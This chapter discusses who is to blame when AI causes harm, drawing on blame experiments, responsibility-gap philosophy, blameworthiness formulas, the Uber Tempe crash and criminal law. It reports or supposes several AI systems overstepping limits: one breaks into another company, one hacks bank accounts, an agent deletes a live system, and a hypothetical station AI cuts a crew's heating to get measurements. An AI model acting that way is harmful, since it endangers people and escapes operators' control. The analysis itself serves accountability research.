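Hidalgo (2021), in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, describes a scenario in which a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker can save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success, so either choice saves 5,000 people on average. In one version, the decision-maker tries to save everyone but fails, and many die. People judged this decision positively when a politician made it and negatively when an algorithm did. They also wanted to hire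 the politician but not the algorithm. When the decision-maker chose to save half the town, they judged the two about equally. People apparently gave the politician credit for trying to save everyone but saw the algorithm as defective.

People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans. They were harder on a human songwriter who plagiarized lesser-known artists than on an AI that did the same, and slightly harder on humans for biased hiring. Hidalgo and colleagues summed up the pattern by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical model, the wrongness of an action rises mainly with the harm for machines and with the harm multiplied by the perceived intention for humans, so serious harm adds much less to the wrongness of a human's action when it seems unintended. Their summary simplifies the data a little, because the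 product of harm and intention also counted for machines, with just over half the weight it had for humans.

People also tended to see a human's action as either fully deliberate or hardly deliberate, but placed machines somewhere in between. They could therefore excuse a driver who swerved to avoid a falling tree and hit a pedestrian. They were less willing to excuse a self-driving car that did the same, and rated its action as slightly more intentional than the driver's.

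Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether the description of the machine matters. They gave 625 people in the UK nine scenarios about "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions made each machine more or less able to plan and act, and more or less able to feel. With every rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted equation has this form:

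wrongness = constant + *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention

The table gives the weights and what they imply for the most harmful accident (harm 1, intention 0) and the most harmful deliberate act (harm 1, intention 1).

| Who acted | Constant | *a* | *b* | *c* | Accident | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.365 | 0.963 |
| Machine that can plan | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.413 | 0.945 |
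| Machine that can't plan | 0.198 | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.578 | 0.800 |

If people judged the polar station this way, they would judge a simple machine more harshly than a human engineer in version 3, where nobody knew about the crew, and less harshly in version 1, where the crew's deaths were the goal. Describing the machine as able to plan removes most of both differences. Averaged over all levels of harm and intention, the gap between judgments of machines and humans fell from 0.0675 to 0.0298.

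Describing the machine as able to feel made no reliable difference, which suggests the public may not share Véliz's view that feeling is what makes a moral agent. But the equation predicts any one person's judgments only roughly. It explained about half of the variation in judgments of humans and 27% of the variation in judgments of machines. The differences between judgments of humans and machines were mostly smaller than in the book.

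### What people think a machine knows

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) fits the slogan about outcomes less well. Stuart and Kneer told 513 people in the US about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season left many people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

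Participants thought the action about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was. They were also about as willing to say the robot knew of the pollution as to say the human did. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings, such as that the robot "had information" about it, participants did not prefer them for the robot. Whether Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on judgments of both wrongness and blame, for both robots and humans. Whether anyone fell ill had little effect on how wrong participants thought the action was.

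Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. When people fell ill, participants also blamed the robot less than the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The difference in the robot's blame between the two outcomes was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant otherwise.

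It also failed to appear in a similar experiment with 347 people in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021). There the robot used the fertilizer despite being aware of a 20% chance of pollution. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A second version had those concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think, and a third also had something like emotions. Participants saw the second and third robots as more reckless than the simplest one and blamed them more, but adding emotions made no difference.

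Participants also thought the company using the robot was less reckless, and its decision less wrong, when the robot was more sophisticated. Blame for the company fell by less, and the drop was not quite statistically significant. A company therefore has something to gain from describing its system as clever and independent. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a marketing team could influence how people judge a machine by rewording its description.

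### A war crime in three countries

In his argument about killer robots, Sparrow described an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment based on this case, with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot, either an experienced human or an AI, kills the surrendering soldiers instead.

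Participants in all three countries thought the bombing almost equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, and the difference was largest in Germany and smallest in the US. But contrary to Sparrow's prediction, they did not find the idea of a responsible machine absurd. On a seven-point scale, average ratings of the AI's moral responsibility were above the midpoint in the US and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan.

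People held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general hardly changed, so some of it seems to have shifted from the pilot to the general. Even so, people held a general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb.

Kneer and Christen connect this to the philosopher John Danaher's 2016 warning that people will want to punish somebody for what machines do even when nobody deserves it, and may pick the wrong target. The experiment supports part of this warning, since participants still held someone responsible when the killer was a machine. But Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility rather than punishment, so the results don't show what sentence anyone would have wanted. The experiment also covered only three countries, all rich and industrialized.

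### Blaming AI agents

More recent experiments involve systems like those now in use. In the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 50 participants judged a case in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user, with average scores of 78.4 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100.

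In a second study, the scores depended on who had chosen the method. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user scored 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the AI chose the method, it scored 73.7 and the user 49.7. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. People would therefore probably blame the station's AI more than an operator who had asked it only for ice measurements, but they would probably blame the operator more if the operator had ordered it to cut the heating.

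Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. So people may blame an AI more than its user, but would blame a person in the AI's place even more.

People who are told they can't blame an AI sometimes shift its share of the fault to the victim or the user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed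 the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Nobody died in these scenarios, but the result is worrying for the station, because a jury that can't blame the AI might blame the crew for not packing warmer clothes.

The results of these studies differ on whether people judge machines or humans more harshly, probably partly because the stories are about different subjects. In the earlier work that Carro and Lagnado review, people mostly blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, blamed machines and humans about equally in healthcare, and blamed the robot on the farm less than a human.

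The scenarios also differ in who else people could blame. The tsunami scenario mentions nobody behind the algorithm, while the farm robot works for a company. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants always judged a subordinate together with whoever was in authority over it. The paper raises the possibility that people would blame the subordinate more if they had only one agent to judge.

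### Bias or good sense?

Judging machines by outcomes may be a bias in which people expect machines to be perfect but don't expect that of each other. Hidalgo connects this bias with experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people were less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though algorithms tended to be more accurate overall. The tsunami town might make the same error by replacing its algorithm with a politician who would take the same gamble.

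People are sometimes harder on humans than on machines, so a preference for humans can't be the whole explanation. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo argues that people apply different moral standards to humans and machines, and that they also change their standards when judging each other. In one study he cites, people reacted more strongly to a student who threw a bottle at a protest if the student belonged to the opposing political side.

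The alternative reading is that a different standard is appropriate for machines. If a machine has no intentions, people can judge it only by its effects, as they would a faulty brake. A machine's error may also be a better predictor of future errors than a person's, since every copy of the machine may have the same fault.

That is a good defense of judging a machine by its record over many cases, but not by a single result. The crew in version 2 had a 0.38 chance of surviving. If they had survived, someone who looked only at the outcome would have found nothing wrong, although the AI had made the same decision. The defense also doesn't suit a machine that plans, models people and chooses what to do about them. It is reasonable to ignore aims when judging a brake, but not when judging such a machine, because its aims help predict what it will do next. The participants in the UK study seem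 to have made roughly this adjustment when they judged a planning machine more like a human.

### Learning from misplaced blame

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in PNAS, that AI systems can't be morally responsible but that institutions shouldn't dismiss public anger at them as scapegoating. They treat that anger as evidence of where the people and organizations around a system have failed.

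Their main example is a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

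Killoran and Park sort complaints about AI by the failure each suggests. People who say they don't know how the system works may be pointing to a lack of transparency. Complaints that nobody could overrule it suggest the organization gave it too much authority. If people say it should never have been allowed to put lives at risk, the fault may lie in the purposes and limits its designers gave it. The station's families might make all three complaints, and an inquiry would ask for a different document for each.

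This is a sensible way to use blame, but Killoran and Park don't test whether complaints reliably lead to the right fault. Some of the mock jurors moved the AI's share of the blame to the victim, which is a reason for caution. An inquiry can treat a complaint as a lead, then check it against the logs and the decisions people made.

### A checklist for the judge

Anyone deciding a case like the station can guard against these habits by answering a few questions before settling on a verdict:

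1. Would I reach the same verdict if a person had done this with the same information? If not, can I name a difference that justifies the change, such as a fault that every copy of the machine shares?
2. Would I think the decision just as bad if, by luck, nobody had died?
3. What evidence do I have for words like "knew", "wanted" and "decided", and did the company that sold or used the machine supply them?
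4. Have I considered everyone who could have prevented the death, or only those whom the story mentions?
5. If I take the machine off the list, who gets its share of the blame, and what did they do to deserve it?

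## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users

The case for holding the station's AI accountable is weak, so blame for the crew's deaths has to fall on people or on nobody. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can be blamed for the harm done by a growing class of machines. He called this a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

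### The argument for a gap

Matthias had in mind machines that learn, and so come to behave in ways their makers did not plan. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, quote his reason for thinking it unjust to blame the makers, which is that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". His argument has roughly four premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have known that it might happen.
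2. The people who build and use a learning machine lack that control or that knowledge.
3. The machine doesn't meet the conditions for blame either.
4. When the machine kills someone, somebody nevertheless seems to deserve blame.

The first three claims imply that nobody is to blame, and the fourth makes this a problem. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, therefore describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly intuit is warranted.

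In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that no one can fairly be blamed for deaths caused by a weapon that chooses its own targets. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, and a machine that makes its own choices will do things they never predicted. Sparrow thought blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sends the weapon out doesn't control which targets it picks, and the machine can't suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

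In a true responsibility gap, an investigator who knew everything would still find nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, contrasts this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. Several people were to blame, though it was hard to say how much blame each deserved.

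### Which premises the critics reject

The premise about control is the easiest to test, because it is a factual claim about particular people. It is false in the polar station case, since whoever wrote a score that gave 100 points for the answer and none for lives could have worked out what the AI would do. Matthias's argument is more plausible for a language model that passes every test a careful company could think of, then kills someone in a way nobody foresaw.

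In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice, which people can extend to new kinds of technology. This challenges both the premise that machines can't meet the conditions for blame and the assumption that those conditions are fixed. But if extending the practice only means condemning the machine, the victims' families get less than they might want, because the machine loses nothing.

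Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can be responsible without being at fault. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every reasonable precaution but runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to act as if the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to ask what happened and what care he took, and that he has to answer them. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it. If a driverless lorry hit someone, this could be true of the engineers, the testers, the staff who checked the software against regulations, the designers of the warning display and the user. Kiener therefore thinks such cases involve an abundance of responsibility, rather than the gap Matthias described.

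Kiener rejects the requirement of control and foresight for answerability, but not for blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is even answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made. If Kiener is right, the families of the station's crew could demand an explanation from every company involved without first proving that the company was at fault. That would be valuable, but it might not give them anyone to blame.

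Danaher doesn't reject any of the premises, but he thinks the serious problem is that there is nobody to punish. According to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024), Danaher worries that the public relies on the law to manage its urge to punish, and will lose trust in the law if it can't. Peter Königs replies that penalties designed to prevent future harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice. Gogoshin counts him among the philosophers who think responsibility gaps exist but do no damage.

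Gogoshin also accepts that responsibility gaps arise around AI, but denies that they are unique to AI or caused by it, because she thinks our practices of blame are flawed anyway. Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether gaps exist. They trace the dispute to an older one about whether responsibility depends on facts about people, such as how much control they had, or on our practices of blame. They found no author who took the second view and also believed in a gap. Some of these critics may therefore be disagreeing about what responsibility is rather than about machines.

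Matthias's argument seems sound for a narrow range of deaths, in which everyone involved took proper care. Those deaths resemble the lorry driver's accident, and people had accidents like his long before learning machines existed. The practical danger is that a company will claim everyone took proper care before anyone has examined its choices.

### Listing the choices that made the death possible

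An investigator can find out whether anyone had enough control by listing the choices that made the death possible. For each person who made one, the investigator can ask what they knew or should have known, what else they could have done, and what they would have had to give up to do it.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026, PNAS) divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, which are a useful guide to where the choices are. The last column of this table adds some invented choices to the polar station case.

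| Layer | Who usually decides | Choice at the polar station |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and developer | Giving points for the answer and none for lives |
| Training | Developer | Never testing the AI in an occupied building |
| Deployment | Supplier and operator | Selling the AI without a lock on the heating; installing it where people live |
| Instructions | User | Asking for the measurements, perhaps adding that nothing else matters |
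| Later care | Operator and user | Ignoring an alarm when the rooms cool |

A system may not learn the goal its developers chose, as happened with the first CoinRun agent, so the objective and the training are worth examining separately.

The three versions of the station also point to different people as responsible. In version 2, the worst decision was the choice of score. In version 3, giving weight to life would not have helped, so the investigator should look for whoever left people out of the AI's model or failed to tell it that the station was occupied. In version 1, someone gave a machine that controlled the heating in an occupied building a question that could be answered only if people died. The user and the operator would both have to explain that decision.

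One company may be both developer and operator. OpenAI built the model that broke into Hugging Face and was also running the test that led to the break-in, which seems to be among Hilbert's examples. As he describes it, the operator had disabled the model's safety controls and set it to score well on a security test, and the model found that hacking another company was the fastest way to do so. Because OpenAI filled both roles, it can't blame a careless customer.

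Hilbert thinks that human choices are involved at every layer, and that unpredictability is no excuse. He compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The die's manufacturer doesn't choose which number comes up, but does choose the shape, which fixes the odds. Similarly, a developer who can't predict a particular death may still control how likely such deaths are. This is a good reply to Matthias when the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

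The claim is less convincing when applied to every case, because people may make a choice at each layer without anyone choosing badly. Hilbert and Sparrow both compare developers to parents but draw opposite conclusions. Sparrow has in mind parents whose children have left home, while Hilbert describes parents teaching a 15-year-old to drive in the family car. Most AI systems today are closer to the 15-year-old, because a company still supervises them and can stop them. A developer that has published a model for anyone to copy has lost that control, but it is still responsible for the decision to publish.

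### Putting a number on each person's part

The definition of blameworthiness that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer combines the three questions in one formula. To find someone's degree of blameworthiness for a death, compare what they did, *a*, with something else they could have done, *b*:

degree = (P(death if *a*) − P(death if *b*)) × (*N* − extra cost of *b*) ÷ *N*

The first part is how much more likely the death was because the person did *a* instead of *b*. If *b* would have been no safer, the degree is 0. The second part reduces the degree if *b* would have cost the person more. *N* has to be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less an extra cost reduces the degree. If there were several alternatives, the formula uses the one that gives the highest degree.

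The cost matters because some ways of preventing a death are too much to ask. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raises the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people don't usually blame Bob. If the cost of dying is close to *N*, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0.

Suppose the developer of the station's AI leaves out a lock that would stop the AI from turning off the heating. The developer estimates that the chance of a fatal event at any one station is 0.011 without the lock and 0.001 with it. If the lock would have cost nothing, the developer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.011 − 0.001 = 0.01.

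Later, at one of the stations, an alarm shows that the rooms are cooling, and the operator ignores it. Ignoring it makes the chance of a fatal event 0.55, whereas overriding the AI would have made it 0.05. Overriding would have spoiled some measurements, a loss of 20 on a scale where *N* is 100. The operator's degree is therefore (0.55 − 0.05) × (100 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.40, forty times the developer's.

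But the developer made the same choice for every customer. Suppose there are 1,000 stations with independent risks. The chance of at least one fatal event is 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰⁰ without locks, which is almost 1, and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ with locks, which is about 0.63. The developer's degree for a death somewhere is the difference, about 0.37. The operator's degree for the same outcome is almost 0, because a death was almost certain anyway with 999 other stations lacking locks. If the other stations had locks, the operator's degree would be about 0.15.

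| Outcome | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A death at this station | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| A death at one or more of the 1,000 stations | 0.37 | Almost 0 |
| Deaths at five or more stations | 0.98 | Almost 0 |

The ranking therefore reverses depending on the outcome chosen, but neither version is mistaken. An inquest into the two deaths at this station would use the first row, while a regulator deciding whether the product should have been on sale would use the others. Anyone who asks only about a particular death is likely to place the most responsibility on the last person who could have prevented it.

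The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a fixed amount of blame. For the death at this station, they add up to 0.41. If three people could each have overridden the AI at the same cost, and each expected the others to do nothing, each would have a degree of 0.40, for a total of 1.20. So the operator's lawyer can't reduce the operator's degree just by showing that the developer was careless too.

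Individual degrees of blameworthiness can also be far too low. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects that at least ten others will, so his own decision makes almost no difference and his degree is close to 0, even though together they empty the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group, asking how much its members could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how difficult that would have been. If the fishermen shared no language, the group's degree would also be low.

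They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the group's degree among its members. It adds the members to the group one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each makes on joining. Suppose two officers must turn keys together to override the station's AI, and each rightly expects the other to do nothing. If the figures are otherwise the same as the operator's, each officer alone has a degree of 0, but the pair has 0.40. Whoever joins second adds the whole 0.40, so each officer's average is 0.20.

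A developer who says that a competitor would have sold the same system without a lock is making the same excuse as the fishermen. The excuse is weaker if the companies could easily have agreed to include a lock.

### Whose estimates to use

The formula can use the probabilities a person should have estimated instead of the ones he did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge this way a drunk driver who sincerely believes he is safe, or a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's dangers because he never read the warning. An operator who ignores the alarm out of laziness therefore can't escape blame just because he assumed it was false.

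If the alarm had gone off for no reason every night for a month, a reasonable operator might put the chances of death at 0.06 and 0.05, and the operator's degree would fall from 0.40 to 0.008. The investigator should then ask who left a faulty alarm in place.

A user's part also depends on what they could have known. A user who asks for ice measurements, and has no reason to think that the AI controls the heating, has a degree of 0. Suppose instead that the user knows about the heating and adds that nothing else matters, which raises the crew's chance of dying from 0.02 to 0.62. The user's degree is then 0.60, because they would have lost nothing by leaving out those words. Such an instruction had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the management scenarios.

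These numbers are more precise than the judgments behind them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective. The operator's degree would be 0.49 if *N* were 1,000 and 0.10 if it were 25. The formula also ignores people's reasons for acting. By its definition, someone who diverts a trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one. The station's AI isn't a moral agent, yet it gets a degree of 0.60 in versions 1 and 2 if the formula gives no weight to losing the answer. The formula measures how far someone could have reduced the risk without giving up too much, which is an important part of deserving blame but not all of it. It is probably most useful for showing which estimates a disagreement depends on, and it would be a poor way to set a sentence or a fine.

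### Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains most of the facts needed to assign blame, including a record of what the car detected. The report does not assign blame itself, because the agency investigates accidents to prevent more of them.

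| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Kept going |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Kept going |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
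| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and it was not designed to account for people crossing elsewhere.

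Until the last moments, this case was close to version 3 of the polar station. The system's model contained an object but no person, and nothing suggests that her death served any goal. The system registered a bicycle in its path 1.2 seconds before impact, but it held back the brakes because its developers had given it a rule to do so. Questions about that rule should go to the people who chose it.

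Uber had reason to know that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The company had therefore prepared its staff for a danger that its software did not account for. After the crash, it changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to keep track of their previous positions.

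The braking rule had a more respectable purpose. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it added the one-second delay to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard even to lessen the impact.

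The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing that December, which suggests that it could have kept this protection by doing some engineering work and accepting a delay.

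The figure of 17 out of 20 shouldn't go into the formula as the effect of Uber's decision, because the simulations begin with a pedestrian already in the road. When Uber made that decision, the chance that any particular trip would kill someone was very small. Uber's degree for Herzberg's death would therefore be low, for the same reason that the station developer's is only 0.01. Its degree for a death somewhere in its testing program would be much higher.

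The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put it, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She would have had a clear view of Herzberg at least 5.6 seconds beforehand, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the force of the impact. Watching the road was the operator's job, and she only had to stop watching the show to do it. On these facts, her degree of responsibility for this death is high.

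Her employer, Uber, had made this kind of failure more likely. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It could check on operators using video from inside the cars, but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phone use. People tend to stop watching a system that usually works, which is called automation complacency, and the NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan.

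The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. She had methamphetamine in her blood, and signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, although a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. Her mistake doesn't excuse the design, since a car on a public road has to cope with people who break the rules. The car had no passenger, so there was no user to blame.

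In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The formula may help explain this result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that prosecutors deciding on a charge typically consider which outcomes the defendant is blameworthy for. If the outcome is one woman's death on one night, the operator is most to blame, like the operator who ignores the alarm at the station. That doesn't make it fair to charge only the operator. Uber decided to have her work alone in the car, with little supervision and the Volvo's emergency braking off, and its decisions put many more people at risk than hers did.

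### How the nearest human absorbs the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position that Uber's operator was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

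*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies the idea to a failure at Amazon in December 2025, in which nobody was hurt. Kiro, an AI agent that writes software, was assigned to fix a fault in one of the company's cloud services. It deleted the live system and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because the engineer involved had broader permissions than appropriate. Human engineers needed two people to approve such changes, but nobody had extended this rule to the agent.

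Medsker and Virmani argue that no human could have prevented the outage, since the agent acted before anyone could step in. They seem right about the moment of deletion but not about the weeks before it, when somebody could have narrowed the permissions or extended the rule. "User error" may be accurate, but it applies to only one of the people who could have acted. An investigator would also want to know who set the permissions and who decided that the agent could act without approval.

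Companies often respond to worries about AI by promising that a human will supervise it. Medsker and Virmani point out that this human can serve mainly as someone to blame. They argue that a real supervisor needs to know what the system is about to do and why, and needs enough time to consider it and the power to stop it. Elish's description fits Uber's operator only in part. She had a clear view of the road and could have braked or steered at any time, so she was not a powerless scapegoat. But the system gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact, and her employer knew that operators' attention wandered.

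The station's operator deserves a degree of 0.40 only if the alarm sounded early enough for an override to work. If the rooms were already fatally cold when it sounded, ignoring it made no difference, and the operator's degree is 0 even if their contract made them responsible for the crew's safety.

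## What the law does with a death that no person intended

A contract may require the station's operator to pay for deaths it could not have prevented. Sending someone to prison is harder, because most crimes require a guilty mind, and when an AI kills someone, a prosecutor may not be able to find one.

The AI can't be the defendant. The Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" excludes it, and English private law is similar. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, assumes that AI has no legal personality. An AI system therefore can't be legally responsible for harm, but the people and businesses that use it can.

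Those people may lack the state of mind that the crime requires. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes an example from *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales. In the example, a company lets an AI write to investors and nobody checks the messages. If the AI makes false statements, no employee will have known about them. It is also hard to show that anyone was reckless, since the company may not have foreseen the risk or may have thought it very unlikely.

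The same could be true at the polar station. If someone at the developer knew that the AI would probably freeze the crew, existing law is enough. That person was reckless, and a jury might even find the extreme indifference that makes a killing murder. The case is hard if the AI's model included the danger but no person had thought about it.

### Hallevy's three models

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, set out three possible routes to a conviction: perpetration via another, natural and probable consequence, and direct liability. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) explain how each one works in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability*.

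Under perpetration via another, the law treats the AI as an innocent instrument, like a child whom an adult sends to steal. In Hallevy's example, a programmer designs a factory robot to set fire to the building at night. The robot performs the act and the programmer has the criminal intent, and the law combines the two to hold the programmer liable.

In version 2, where the AI measures ice and knows the risk, this works only if some person wanted the crew dead, because otherwise there is no criminal intent to combine with the machine's act. An operator, for example, might have asked for the measurements because he knew what the AI would do to get them. He would then be a murderer, even though the deaths were only a side effect of the AI's plan.

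The natural-and-probable-consequence model covers programmers and users who did not know about the offense but should have. In Hallevy's example, an autopilot is instructed to protect its mission. The human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, and the system treats this as a threat and kills him, perhaps by cutting off his air. This is closer to the obstacle version of the station than to version 2, since the autopilot kills the pilot to stop him. But Hallevy would convict the programmer of homicide for negligently telling a machine to pursue a goal without restricting it from taking human life, and that reason applies to both.

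This model is the most promising of the three for version 2, but it may not cover the people who made the most important decisions. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* compares it with the Australian crime of manslaughter by criminal negligence, which requires a very serious lapse and a high risk of death or really serious injury. The developer who left out the lock on the heating raised the chance of a fatal event at each station from 0.001 to 0.011, and a defense lawyer would argue that 1% is not a high risk. The operator who ignored the alarm left the crew with a 0.55 chance of dying. The operator would be much easier to convict, although the developer made the same choice for a thousand stations.

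Hallevy would go further if the programmer was already using the AI to commit a crime. If someone sent an AI to rob a bank and it shot a person who resisted, the sender would be liable for the killing, even if the sender had planned no violence. This rule can't apply to measuring ice, which isn't a crime. The rule, known as the natural-and-probable-consequence doctrine, is also controversial when all the offenders are human. California's Supreme Court endorsed it in 1996, and the state's legislature abolished it for murder in 2018.

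Under direct liability, the AI itself is guilty if it performs the prohibited act and has the required mental state. In version 2 it cuts the heating, and its model contains the 0.62 chance of death, so it looks reckless if "conscious" disregard only means having that information and acting anyway. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) accepted that perhaps machines should not be criminally liable, but argued that their liability is an "odd consequence" that "is inevitable" unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

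*‘Hard AI Crime’* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) gives a good reason to think the station's AI isn't criminally liable. Besides a guilty mind, criminal law requires that the defendant be able to respond to moral reasons, which the AI can't do.

Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam criticize all three of Hallevy's models for looking for "the programmer". They imagine a self-driving car that kills an elderly widow. The company that designed the car has 2,000 programmers around the world and bought the hardware from a manufacturer known for skimping on safety. They seem right that none of the models covers the manufacturer. But the manufacturer could still face an ordinary charge of negligence, so the example mainly shows that an investigator shouldn't stop at Hallevy's models.

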